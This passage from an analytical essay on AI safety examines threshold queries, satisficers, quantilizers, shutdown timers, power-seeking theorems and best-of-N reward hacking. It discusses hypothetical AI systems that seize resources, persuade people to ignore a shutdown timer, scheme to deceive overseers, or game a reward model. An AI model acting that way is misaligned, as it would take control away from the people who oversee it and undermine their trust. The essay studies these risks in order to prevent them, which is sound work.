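With only the capped utility, the agent takes over the factories. Under the 0.95 rule, it might do any of the three. With the penalty, it paints the car once for any λ between 0 and 980. Above 980, the penalty for painting the car exceeds the reward, so the agent does better by doing nothing. The range is wide because painting a car hardly changes the world. It would be much narrower for the tasks Dalrymple has in mind, which he calls pivotal processes, because their purpose is to change the course of events.

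**Uncertainty about what people will do.** The penalty gives the system a new reason to control people. Suppose a neighbour has a 0.9 chance of driving to work, and the noise of the paint sprayer would lower it to 0.8. If divergence is the difference between the two probabilities, it is 0.1. The system could reduce the divergence to zero by interfering with the neighbour's choices to bring the chance back to 0.9.

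Dalrymple's remedy draws on infrabayesianism, a mathematical framework in which an agent considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its worst case. The system treats any value from 0 to 1 as possible for the neighbour's usual chance of driving, instead of assuming it is 0.9. If the system leaves the neighbour alone, the sprayer changes that chance by at most 0.1, whatever the true value is. If the system forces the chance to 0.9 and the true value was 0, the divergence is 0.9, so leaving people alone has the better worst case.

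This works only while the system can't predict how people will respond to it. Dalrymple acknowledges that someone could remove the provision and give the system a detailed model of how human nervous systems respond to language. The resulting plan might then be full of persuasion. He classes this as misuse, which he hopes to prevent with controls on computing hardware. The provision also limits what the system can plan, because the more uncertainty the designers build in, the less a plan can rely on anyone's cooperation. If the system can't predict whether a shopkeeper will sell it paint, every plan that relies on the shopkeeper fails in the worst case.

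### What counts as divergence?

The penalty needs a way to measure divergence, but Dalrymple's list doesn't define one. A reader raised the issue in the comments, describing a catastrophe in which AI-driven persuasion makes everyone effectively insane. The reader doubted that anyone could specify this formally without first settling what good reasoning is. Dalrymple answered that the system would have to prove only descriptive claims about its plan, and that the penalty and the uncertainty about people would steer the search away from plans that propagandise to humans.

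The reader then asked how he would define divergence. Almost anything the system does will have butterfly effects on the future, so the definition has to allow those effects while ruling out propaganda. Someone else replied next, conceding that the reply didn't directly answer the question. They suggested that propaganda might be unnecessary if countries had already agreed to follow the plan, and that a short time limit would make lasting changes to people's values less likely. In his own answer, Dalrymple explains what the penalty should achieve, but not how to compute it.

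One partial solution is to compare forecasts instead of exact histories, as in the example of the neighbour. Painting a car may change next month's weather, but not in a way anyone could predict, so the forecast stays the same. This deals with most butterfly effects, but someone must still decide which predictable changes matter and by how much. For example, repainting every car in a city might involve more physical matter than changing who governs it.

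A participant in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion thought the difficulty was exaggerated, because the operator could ask for ten paperclips and add that the world should otherwise go on as usual. The participant argued that an AI that can't understand the second part has no better chance of understanding the first. This is a reasonable point about comprehension, and it is stronger now that language models can interpret such requests. But the first part only requires a way to recognise paperclips, while "as usual" covers everything else in the world. The search also has to use that understanding to rank plans. Dalrymple wants a formal specification so that safety doesn't depend on human feedback about which plans look acceptable.

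Another reader objected that some of the mathematics the plan relies on, including infrabayesianism, was unfinished. Dalrymple said this was basically correct and gave the plan about a 30% chance of working in time.

### Adding a time limit

Dalrymple's last limit is a shutdown timer. Nothing that happens after the timer expires affects the system's score, so power is useful to the system only if it helps before then. If the deadline for the pink car is noon on Friday, a factory that would take a year to build has no value, and neither does a recount on Friday afternoon.

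A timer also avoids some of the trouble with a shutdown button, which a system may have a reason to disable. One reader asked what would stop the system from persuading people to ignore the timer. Dalrymple replied that it would have no reason to, because extra time adds nothing to its score. The exception is a system that has come to pursue a different aim, and he relies on formal verification to rule that out. He also hopes the system will care about shutting itself down gracefully on time, since indifference to the future might not be enough.

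But the deadline excludes later harms from the score as well as later benefits. If the paint poisons the groundwater the following month, or a helper keeps running after the original system has stopped, the score doesn't change. To rule out such outcomes, the specification has to refer to events before noon on Friday, for instance by counting the release of an uncontrolled helper as failure.

How much protection a timer gives also depends on its length and how quickly the system can act. A few hours is enough for a car. In an earlier account of the plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple suggested that the coalition running it might set the limit at some number of decades. The coalition would have to balance the harm of locking the world into one arrangement against the time needed to solve a more ambitious version of alignment. Over decades, a system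 has plenty of time to benefit from acquiring factories, money and political influence. A timer of that length still removes any reason to plan for the distant future, but keeping the system from seeking power would depend mostly on the other limits.

### Which part of the pull does the threshold remove?

A threshold on the probability of success removes the reason to pursue every small gain, as long as the system follows the rule. That reason is a large part of the argument for instrumental convergence, and a cap on utility alone doesn't remove it.

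The pull towards power returns if ordinary means can't reach the threshold. Suppose painting the car outdoors has only a 0.9 chance of success because of the weather. Under the 0.95 rule, every acceptable plan then needs something extra, perhaps a garage. A threshold of 0.999999 might require control over much more. To set the threshold, an operator therefore needs to know roughly what modest plans can achieve, and for a new kind of task nobody may know.

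Even when a modest plan meets the threshold, the threshold gives the system no reason to choose it over the plan that takes over the factories. Dalrymple's penalty would give it one if someone could define divergence well enough. Without that penalty, the danger depends on how many of the acceptable plans are harmful and how the system chooses among them.

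## Are most good-enough plans harmless?

In the running example, one in a trillion of the outputs in S is dangerous, but that figure is only an illustration. An operator who draws at random from S will almost certainly get a safe output if the real share is anywhere near that figure, but will probably get a dangerous one if most of S is dangerous, even if the threshold looks modest. People who work on AI safety disagree about the share by many orders of magnitude, partly because they count different things.

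### Why dangerous plans might be rare

The optimistic case depends on the claim that an output is dangerous only if something selected it to serve a harmful aim. A battery design that also helped an AI take control of the power grid would need many details to be right at once, which would almost never happen by chance. On this view, working out how to take over the world is extremely difficult, so the outputs that would achieve it must be extremely rare, and S should be larger than D by many orders of magnitude.

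There is a gap in this argument, because an output can be rare in X without being rare in S. Let T be the set of all outputs in X that would give someone or something overwhelming control if people used them, whether or not they pass the threshold. Suppose T has 2^60 members, which is about one in a trillion of the outputs in X. Then:

number of takeover outputs in S = |T| × (share of T that passes)

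In the running example, about one in a trillion of all outputs passes. If the outputs in T pass at that same rate, S contains 2^20 of them, the million dangerous outputs in the earlier table. If half of T passes, S contains 2^59 of them, and they make up half of S.

The pass rate depends on the kind of score. If the operator can calculate f from a battery design, a text about taking over the world fails unless it also works as a battery design, and there is no reason for the two to go together. But if f is the forecast cost of home storage in ten years, many of the outputs in T could pass, because plans that gather power tend to score well. The rarity argument is therefore much stronger for designs and proofs than for plans.

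Defenders of the argument accept that it fails for very ambitious requests, such as one for 10^30 paperclips. At a gram each, these would weigh more than 150 times as much as the Earth, so no harmless plan could meet the threshold. They would use threshold queries only for goals that most passing outputs achieve without gathering power. To choose such goals, as to set the threshold, the operator must know roughly what the passing plans look like.

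### Plans that are unsafe because of what they omit

Experience in computer security suggests that things often become dangerous without anyone choosing them for being dangerous. A system is secure only if someone has thought of every gap, and missing even one can expose it.

Suppose a company asks a powerful AI for a plan to cure cancer. The plan rents computers online and stores its results in a database, along with backups of the AI itself. The company's staff read every step and find nothing suspicious, and the AI never considered taking over anything. But no step in the plan sets a proper password for the database. Strangers find it within hours, copy the AI, strip out its safety training and use it for their own purposes. The AI could have predicted this, but the company didn't ask about security, and the password makes no difference to whether the plan cures cancer.

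Plans with harmful gaps could easily make up most of S. Suppose a plan has 50 places where an omission would leave it vulnerable, and each has an independent 95% chance of being handled correctly. About 92% of such plans would have at least one gap. Not every gap leads to serious harm, but a plan with one that does is in D, regardless of intent.

Defenders of the rarity argument reply that this is a different threat from the one they want to remove. An operator who has ruled out deliberate selection no longer faces a superintelligent adversary, only accidents and human hackers. The company could have kept the AI on a machine with no internet connection and carried out the plan on another. The critics answer that people could have kept language models off the internet too, but they didn't. They also point out that a technology can be dangerous because its users don't understand it, as a nuclear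 reactor would have been for James Watt if nobody had told him about radiation.

If unsafe plans are common, a system also needs very little influence to steer towards one. Two databases might suit the cancer project equally well, even though only one has weak default settings. A system that controls only this choice could make a leak much more likely and still give only true reasons for its choice. The defenders respond that being able to pick which detail to control is already a lot of influence. If a system has to return one of two randomly chosen plans, those plans will rarely differ in the detail that matters.

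The defenders are right that accidents are easier to deal with. A review that finds 90% of accidental gaps removes most of the danger they pose, whereas an adversary would put a gap where the review is most likely to miss it. But the defenders' original claim, that an output is dangerous only if something selected it for a harmful aim, is too strong. It holds at most for outputs that would be dangerous even when careful people use them.

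### Random plans for ambitious goals

Rob Bensinger makes the pessimistic case in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He imagines drawing a random plan, weighted by length, from all the plans that anyone could write in some formal language. We know only that the plan would achieve a superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed (whole-brain emulation). Bensinger claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

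He gives three reasons. The task is so hard that success usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to succeed if it involves gathering resources and eliminating threats. Finally, people count as both resources and threats, because they are made of useful materials, depend on other useful materials such as food, water and air, and might build a rival AI.

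In Bensinger's view, as with the battery company's plan, the steps are dangerous whether or not the AI wants anything. This conflicts with the optimistic claim, because the plan is harmful even though it was selected only for success at a hard task.

The two sides disagree less than it seems about easy tasks. Bensinger's claim is about goals far beyond anything people have achieved, and the optimists exclude overly ambitious goals from theirs. Developing a cheaper home battery is probably an easy task, while making 10^30 paperclips certainly isn't. The two sides disagree about everything in between, including most of the tasks people would want a superhuman system to do.

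The last of the three reasons is the weakest, because people have completed many enormous projects without trying to remove everyone who might interfere. MIRI answers that those projects were devised by humans, who have largely overlapping values and ways of thinking, and that a random plan is not. This is a fair reply about random plans, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on the plan being drawn at random.

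### What a satisficer would choose

Turner's work on power-seeking makes a similar argument precise. He works with a utility, so higher is better, and defines a satisficer as an agent that picks at random, with equal probability, among the options above a threshold t. If C is the finite set of outcomes the agent can bring about, the chance that it picks something from a subset B is:

P(B | u) = |{c in B : u(c) > t}| / |{c in C : u(c) > t}|

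The chance is 0 if nothing passes. If the members of C are lotteries over outcomes, the same definition works with expected utility in place of utility.

The theorem compares a small set of outcomes, A, with a larger set, B. B contains n copies of A if there are n ways of swapping pairs of outcomes, each of which turns A into a different part of B and leaves the other copies unchanged. In Turner's example, a robot chooses between a cherry, an apple and a banana. If A is {cherry} and B is {apple, banana}, swapping the cherry with the apple turns A into {apple} and leaves {banana} unchanged. Swapping the cherry with the banana turns A into {banana} and leaves {apple} unchanged, so B contains two copies of A.

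When B contains n copies of A, every utility function u satisfies:

|{u′ in orbit(u) : P(B | u′) > P(A | u′)}| ≥ n × |{u′ in orbit(u) : P(A | u′) > P(B | u′)}|

As before, the orbit contains every way of shuffling u's numbers among the outcomes. For example, if the three fruits have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible assignments:

| Threshold | Fruits that pass | Assignments favouring the cherry | Assignments favouring the other two | Ties | Average chance of apple or banana |
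|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2/3 |

At a threshold of 7, the satisficer behaves like a maximiser and chooses the apple or banana in two-thirds of the assignments. Lowering the threshold changes the number of ties, but the average chance of choosing the apple or banana stays at 2/3. If the cherry stands for an outcome the agent can reach without much power, and a thousand other fruits stand for outcomes that require a lot of power, the average chance of choosing one of those thousand is 1,000 in 1,001 at every threshold that at least one fruit meets.

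*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* attributes this result to a property it calls retargetability. A way of choosing is retargetable from A to B if every setting that favours A can be changed by n different permutations into settings that favour B, with no two of the resulting settings the same. A satisficer has this property because its choices depend only on the utilities of outcomes, not on their labels. So do an agent that minimises utility, an agent that accepts only plans with a utility of exactly 1, and a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every plan the same probability.

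This result is discouraging for an operator because no rule based only on the expected utility of plans can avoid the tendency, whatever the threshold. A rule can avoid it by favouring some outcomes for other reasons. The paper's simplest example is a "stubborn" procedure that always chooses A, regardless of its settings. Turner's more practical example is imitation, since a system that copies people is biased towards the sorts of things people do.

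The theorem is only about the number of outcomes. The paper also applies it to the first move in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can go left, right, up or down, or jump. An agent that picks the move with the highest immediate reward favours one of the other four moves over "down" for at least four times as many reward assignments as the reverse. The reason is that there are more of them, not that "down" is a weak move. The theorem supports a conclusion about power only if most outcomes really are out of reach without power, which is a claim about the world.

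Gaining power does not necessarily lead to harm. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people might remove options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. So a plan that needs a lot of resources is not automatically in D, though it gives whoever carries it out more ways to cause serious harm.

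### Random outcomes and random actions

Choosing an outcome at random and steering towards it is very different from acting at random. In Pac-Man, an agent that picks one of the game's possible endings at random and then steers towards it will usually have to survive the first level, because most of the endings come later. A character that moves at random bumps into walls until a ghost catches it. So the argument doesn't imply that a program acting at random would take over anything.

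A simple maze shows how large the difference can be. It starts with a corridor of 20 steps. At each step, one of four moves leads onwards, and the other three end the game there. Beyond the corridor are 1,000 other endings, for a total of 1,020. A player who moves at random gets through the corridor about once in a trillion attempts. A player who picks an ending at random and knows how to reach it gets through 98% of the time.

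Suppose getting through the corridor stands for gaining power, and the threshold for good enough is so low that every ending passes. An ending drawn at random from the 1,020 nearly always has a powerful player. A random sequence of moves nearly always leaves the player stopped in the corridor, three-quarters of the time at the first step. Whether most good-enough plans are harmless therefore depends on whether we draw from endings or from sequences of moves.

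If the threshold instead requires an ending beyond the corridor, the answers agree. Every sequence of moves that passes the threshold gets through the corridor, however unlikely that was before the threshold was applied. A threshold query also discards gibberish, so it isn't reassuring that most random texts are gibberish. If a task requires power, only plans that acquire it remain.

### How should plans be weighted?

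The output of a threshold query is a text, and many texts can describe nearly the same plan. So the share of S that lies in D depends on whether we count each text once, count each outcome once, or give some texts more weight than others.

Bensinger weights plans by length. The usual way to do this is to halve a text's weight for every extra bit it contains:

weight(x) = 2^(−length of x in bits)

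It isn't clear that this favours lethal plans. Consider two plans for the same goal. The modest plan has ten details, each with four options, and works only if all ten are right. The other plan also has ten details with four options each, but it first gathers so much money and equipment that it works with any combination of them. One version of the modest plan passes, while 4^10, or about a million, versions of the other do. If every text counts equally, the plan that gathers resources is about a million times more likely.

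But that plan also has to explain how to gather the money and equipment. If the explanation takes r extra bits, then under the length weighting:

weight of the resource-gathering plans / weight of the modest plan = 2^(20 − r)

The two are equally likely when r is 20 bits, which is less than three typed characters. A workable account of how to acquire vast resources would be far longer, so the modest plan would be much more likely in this example. But a real plan has thousands of details that could go wrong, and spare resources might compensate for most of them. Which plan is more likely depends on whether the flexibility that power provides, measured in bits, exceeds the length of the instructions for getting it. Nobody has calculated either number for a real task.

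This is a serious weakness in Bensinger's argument as he states it. He selects plans only for success, so a plan that succeeds with 99.99% probability gets no more weight than one that succeeds by luck. A full plan for taking over the world might well be longer than a plan that just does the task. The argument is stronger for tasks where no short harmless plan exists, or where the shortest plan is to build a powerful AI and let it do the rest.

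### A toy case

To see the effect of the weighting, suppose an operator has 10 possible plans that need few resources and 1,000 that need many. With an easy threshold, 8 of the low-resource plans and 600 of the high-resource plans pass. With a hard threshold, only 50 plans pass, and all of them are high-resource.

| Threshold | Low-resource plans that pass | High-resource plans that pass | Chance of a low-resource plan, equal weights | Chance if each low-resource plan has 1,000 times the weight |
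|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 91% |
| Easy | 8 | 600 | 1.3% | 93% |
| Hard | 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% |

With equal weights, the easy threshold barely raises the chance of drawing a low-resource plan, compared with no threshold. Low-resource plans are slightly more likely to pass than the others, but there are so few of them that a random draw from S still picks one only 8 times in 608.

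The weighting matters far more. At the easy threshold, a weight of 75 to 1 gives an even chance of a low-resource plan, and 1,000 to 1 gives 93%. The remaining 7% chance of a high-resource plan would be far too high if such plans were usually catastrophic. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take a weight of about 75,000 to 1.

At the hard threshold, no weighting can help, because no harmless plans are left to favour. The operator has to lower the threshold or drop the request. An easy threshold is therefore useful mainly because it keeps some modest plans in S, where a good choosing method can find them.

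These numbers are based on the pessimists' assumption that high-resource plans outnumber the others by a hundred to one. An optimist would reverse the ratio for ordinary tasks. The last row would stay the same because no plan can complete that task without great power.

### Does a count predict what a real system will do?

Even exact counts of D and S would predict a system's answers only if it chose from S roughly at random. MIRI claims that current machine learning is on track to produce systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of a civilisation of brilliant humans, but concedes in a footnote that neither comparison is a particularly good approximation.

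*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes this kind of reasoning in a related debate. It responds to an argument in a report by AI risk researcher Joe Carlsmith about schemers, which are AIs that deceive people about their aims in order to gain power later. According to the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, since a schemer could have almost any goal while a non-schemer must have a fairly specific one.

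The same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers, and an enormous number of rules fit those 992 but give arbitrary answers to the rest. A rule drawn at random from all those that fit would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. The trained network generalised anyway, because training strongly favours some rules over others.

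Turner now largely agrees with this criticism, and has joked that writing two papers of irrelevant counting arguments made him an expert on them. He most regrets that the first paper treats reward as something a trained agent tries to get. In training, reward mostly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote to the second paper that this doesn't ensure the agent will optimise reward in new situations. Turner says he misdirected thousands of hours of his own research by treating reward as the agent's goal.

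But he hasn't withdrawn the mathematics. He still thinks the second paper is informative about agents that choose actions by their consequences, and he still worries about people building agents out of language models and instructing them to complete large projects. The theorem applies in full if an operator lists possible outcomes and draws one at random from those that pass. It is much less informative about a language model asked for a battery plan, because that model has never drawn at random from all the plans that would work.

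Thorstad similarly extends his example of the old lady by adding blackmail and murder to her helper's options, which doesn't make the helper much more likely to do wrong. Likewise, the number of dangerous plans in S may hardly matter if a system with good values chooses the plan, though it matters a great deal if the plan is drawn at random. But the operator usually doesn't know whether the system has good values, which is why they use a threshold.

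The training data of current language models also supports the optimists' view. These models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so their plans resemble human plans far more than random ones. Bensinger replies that a system doesn't have to be like a person to predict people well, just as a weather model doesn't have to be like a cloud. The system might imitate people through some alien optimisation process, which could produce very different plans on harder problems.

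This reply is stronger for new tasks than for familiar ones. People have written many plans for cutting manufacturing costs, and an operator can compare a model's battery plan with them. But nobody has written a successful plan for whole-brain emulation. To find one, a system would have to go beyond the examples it learned from, where its tendency to produce ordinary human plans would be least reliable.

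## How can one good-enough output be chosen without choosing an extreme one?

A system will rarely return a harmful plan if it gives the harmful plans a small enough total probability, even when they make up most of the good-enough plans. An operator can set these probabilities. We assume for now that the system follows its instructions and that only the score may be wrong.

In 2015, the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed weighting plans by how likely people would be to choose them, and called the resulting agent a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

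### Drawing from the best of what people do

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution p, which gives each output x a probability p(x). In the battery example, p(x) might be the chance that a competent engineer would submit design x. The agent ranks the designs by utility and works down from the top until the designs it has covered have a total probability of q. It then draws one of them at random, keeping their relative probabilities:

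Q(x) = p(x) / q if x is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

If the cut-off falls partway through a design's probability, that design keeps only the part above the cut-off. With q = 0.1, the agent picks at random from the best tenth of what engineers would submit. With q = 1, it imitates the engineers. As q approaches zero, it picks the best design any engineer might submit.

A quantilizer is therefore one way to answer a threshold query. The cut-off acts as the threshold t, and the base distribution determines how the agent chooses among the outputs that pass. In the running example, a quantilizer that gives all 2^100 outputs equal probability and uses q = 2^−40 draws evenly from S, which amounts to log₂(1/q) = 40 bits of optimisation. But an even draw does not protect against the tendency to seek power described in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, so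 the base distribution has to favour ordinary plans.

### Why unknown harms grow by at most 1/q

Let c(x) be the harm that output x would cause, which may be any number from zero upwards. No output is more than 1/q times as likely under Q as under p. Writing E for the average, this gives:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ Σ (p(x) / q) c(x) = E_p[c] / q

The derivation never uses the content of c, so the operator doesn't need to know what the harm is, which designs would cause it, or whether the score rewards it.

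Suppose one in a billion of the designs that engineers would submit has a fault that leads to disaster. If c is 1 for those designs and 0 for all others, the average of c is the probability of disaster. With q = 0.001, that probability is at most one in a billion divided by one in a thousand, or one in a million. It reaches one in a million only if every faulty design ranks in the top thousandth, perhaps because the fault makes the battery cheaper. If the cheapest design has the fault, a maximiser chooses it every time.

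Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. Let R be any rule whose expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution for every possible c. If c is 1 for a single output x and 0 for the rest, the guarantee becomes R(x) ≤ p(x)/q. Since x can be any output, this limits the probability of every output. The quantilizer gets the most utility within those limits because it gives the best output as much probability as its limit allows, then continues down the ranking until the total reaches 1.

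The same reasoning counts against a more common way of combining imitation with optimisation: adding a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score and maximising the sum. An agent that does this usually settles on one action. If a million actions were equally likely under p, that action becomes a million times as likely, and all of the hidden harm might come from it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the possible loss has no limit when the actions form a continuous range.

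### What the base distribution has to supply

If one in a thousand of engineers' own designs led to disaster, the bound for q = 0.001 would be 1, which is no protection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. It also warns that lowering q towards zero appears to improve performance while raising the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. An operator who has lowered q several times without an accident will be tempted to do it again.

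The inequality also limits how useful a quantilizer can be, because success is a quantity that is never negative either. If one human plan in a million would complete a task, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 completes it at most once in a thousand attempts. To succeed nearly every time, it needs a q of about one in a million, and then a hidden harm may become a million times more likely. In general, when q equals the success rate of the base distribution:

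chance of harm ≤ (chance of harm under p) / (chance of success under p)

For the one-in-a-billion fault, this bound is one in a thousand, which is fairly reassuring for tasks that people sometimes manage. For whole-brain emulation, a human plan may be so unlikely to succeed that the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

A good base distribution also offers some protection against the agent building a maximiser, as a satisficer might. People rarely build one, and in any single decision the agent is at most 1/q times as likely to do so as they are. However, *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the same rule when it improves itself or builds other agents.

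### When the score also misses benefits

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are only harmful, but ordinary actions may have large hidden effects in both directions. Suppose 1% of what people do causes an unforeseen loss of 100 units and another 1% brings an unforeseen gain of 100, so people break even on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might draw entirely from the harmful 1% and lose 100 units every time. This multiplies the average harm by 100, which is within the guaranteed limit of 1/q, but it also removes the gains that made human behaviour acceptable.

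Carey works out which rule is best under different assumptions. An action's true performance is U + I, where U is the utility the designer wrote down and I is a hidden reward that the designer left out. The agent has human demonstrations, whose average hidden reward is at least −k. In other words, people may forget to mention something important, but they mostly get it right when they do the task themselves. The rule with the best guaranteed performance then depends on how large I can be in each direction:

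| Possible hidden reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer | Average U of its choices − k/q |
| Never below −c | Maximiser or imitator, whichever gives more | Highest U − c, or average U of the demonstrations − k |
| Unlimited in both directions | Imitator | Average U of the demonstrations − k |

In the first case, the best q depends on k. For example, suppose the demonstrations have an average U of 50, with 65 for the top half and 80 for the top tenth. With k = 1, imitation guarantees 49, q = 0.5 guarantees 63 and q = 0.1 guarantees 70. With k = 4, these become 46, 57 and 40, so q = 0.5 is now best. With k = 20, imitation is best. Someone setting q therefore needs an estimate of how much hidden harm people already cause, which is hard to get because the harm is hidden.

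The first case seems to fit a battery design reasonably well, since a cost score is more likely to omit a fire risk than a huge benefit. It fits plans with long-lasting effects on the world less well, because nobody can say in advance that ordinary human actions have no large benefits that a quantilizer might lose.

### Three games with a misleading score

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. In the first, a car starts in a valley between two hills and has to reach a finish line as quickly as possible. The second rewards a simulated one-legged robot for staying up and moving forward. The third is pinball with a penalty for one trick.

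| Game | Score the agents received | What a maximiser learned to do | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Stay on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | 901 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Lean forward and fall over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Trap the ball between two bumpers, where it keeps bouncing | 380 |

Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the top fraction q of the demonstrations, ranked by the misleading score. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on the designer's true measure in all three games.

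Quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation in Hopper, but those with a larger q gained little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This is the opposite of what the theory suggests, because Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where the hidden reward can never be positive. Quantilizing outperformed the maximisers on these tasks but beat imitation only in Hopper, although the paper's abstract reports that it outperformed the baselines.

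One possible reason is the small amount of data. The top hundredth of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with about 38 demonstrations in Hopper. A network that learns from four games may imitate them badly, and the guarantee applies only to an exact quantilizer. The experiments support quantilizing as an improvement on maximising a bad score, but they don't show that it reliably improves on copying people.

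### How much can a quantilizer select?

A quantilizer scores about as well as a perfect optimiser whose answers can be at most log₂(1/q) bits long, give or take a constant number of bits. The limit is about 10 bits when q is 0.001 and about 30 bits, less than four typed characters, when q is one in a billion.

A base distribution can weight strategies by length, so that an n-bit strategy has a probability of about 2^−n. A quantilizer whose q is no larger than the probability of the best n-bit strategy then chooses only strategies that score at least as well as that one.

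The other half uses a numbered list of strategies drawn from the base distribution with a fixed pseudo-random generator, so that anyone can reproduce it. About one in every 2^n strategies on the list belongs to the top 2^−n, so the first of these should appear at around position 2^n, and writing down its position, m, takes about n bits. An optimiser limited to slightly more than n bits can therefore output "use strategy number m" and do at least as well as a typical choice by the quantilizer.

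A quantilizer and an optimiser with restricted output can score equally well, but their safety depends on what the output bits select from. If an optimiser picks from 1,000 fresh draws of ordinary human plans, which takes about ten bits, it can return a harmful plan only if at least one of the draws is harmful. The chance of harm is then at most 1,000 times that of a single draw, which matches the quantilizer's bound. If the same ten bits select from a list of arbitrary computer programs, they might pick one that builds a maximiser. This difference weakens some critics' argument that quantilizers add little because researchers had already considered making a superintelligence safe by restricting its output and were not satisfied with the idea.

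### Taking the best of N answers from a language model

People already use a similar method, best-of-N sampling, with language models. A language model writes N answers to the same question, a reward model trained to predict how good people would find each answer scores them, and the operator keeps the one with the highest score. The model's usual answers serve as the base distribution, and N corresponds to 1/q. With N = 1,000, the chosen answer belongs to the top thousandth of that distribution about 63% of the time. To match a quantilizer with q = 0.01 more closely, an operator could generate 10,000 answers and pick one at random from the top 100. Generating enough answers becomes impractical when q is one in a billion.

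Keeping the answer that the reward model scores highest risks the winner's curse. The highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, and the highest-scoring answer may likewise be the one whose score most exceeds its actual quality.

Suppose 30% of a model's answers to a maths question are right, and the reward model scores right answers above ordinary wrong ones. But one answer in 1,000 is wrong in a way that happens to get a higher score than any right answer. With these invented numbers, best-of-N improves quickly and then collapses:

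| Number of answers, N | Chance that at least one has the misleading flaw | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 76% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 98% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.7% |

A threshold avoids the collapse if the operator sets it at a score that right answers reach and ordinary wrong ones don't. In that case 30.1% of answers pass, made up of 30% that are right and 0.1% that are wrong. Simon's rule of taking the first answer that passes then gives a right answer 99.7% of the time, after about three attempts on average. This is better than best-of-N at any N, and extra computing power does no damage because the search has already stopped. But if the operator sets the threshold above the scores of all the right answers, every answer that passes is wrong.

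How badly selection goes wrong depends critically on how often the score makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general version of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They show that when large errors are common enough (a long tail), optimising the measure can make the true result worse.

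Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using several real language models and a reward model called OASST. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell here too, even though the reward model gave the chosen answers high scores.

They also prove a limit that applies to every method of choosing among sampled answers. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary answers. Suppose the operator wants to match some better way of answering, and let C measure how much more often that way gives its answers than the language model does. For a quantilizer, C is exactly 1/q. For any method, there is a case in which it falls short by at least:

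¼ × √(C × ε²)

If ε² is 0.0001, the typical error on ordinary answers is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for answers that are 10,000 times rarer than usual, the shortfall can be at least 0.25. A reward model that looks accurate in everyday use may therefore be inaccurate on exceptional answers. Quantilizing limits this error when q isn't too small. Squared error is never negative, so Taylor's bound applies to it. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer raises the typical error from 0.01 to at most 0.1.

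### Finding the point to stop

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study how the true quality of the chosen answer changes with N. They prove that under fairly general conditions the average quality changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates it a little, since steady improvement is one of the four possibilities. Having only one turning point helps an operator search for the best N, because the search can't get stuck on a lesser peak.

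Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for that point. It can adjust N or make the choice among the N answers less strict. In the second case, an answer with score r is chosen with probability proportional to e^(λr). At λ = 0, all N answers are equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows, the rule approaches best-of-N. They also propose setting N to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. This method has only one setting to adjust and comes very close to the theoretically best balance between a high score and staying near the model's usual answers.

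HedgeTune needs a set of answers for which the operator knows the true quality as well as the score. That is realistic for school maths but not for a ten-year plan. The method also finds the best average, which a rare disaster may hardly affect. If one answer in a million is catastrophic, a test on 1,000 answers will almost certainly contain none.

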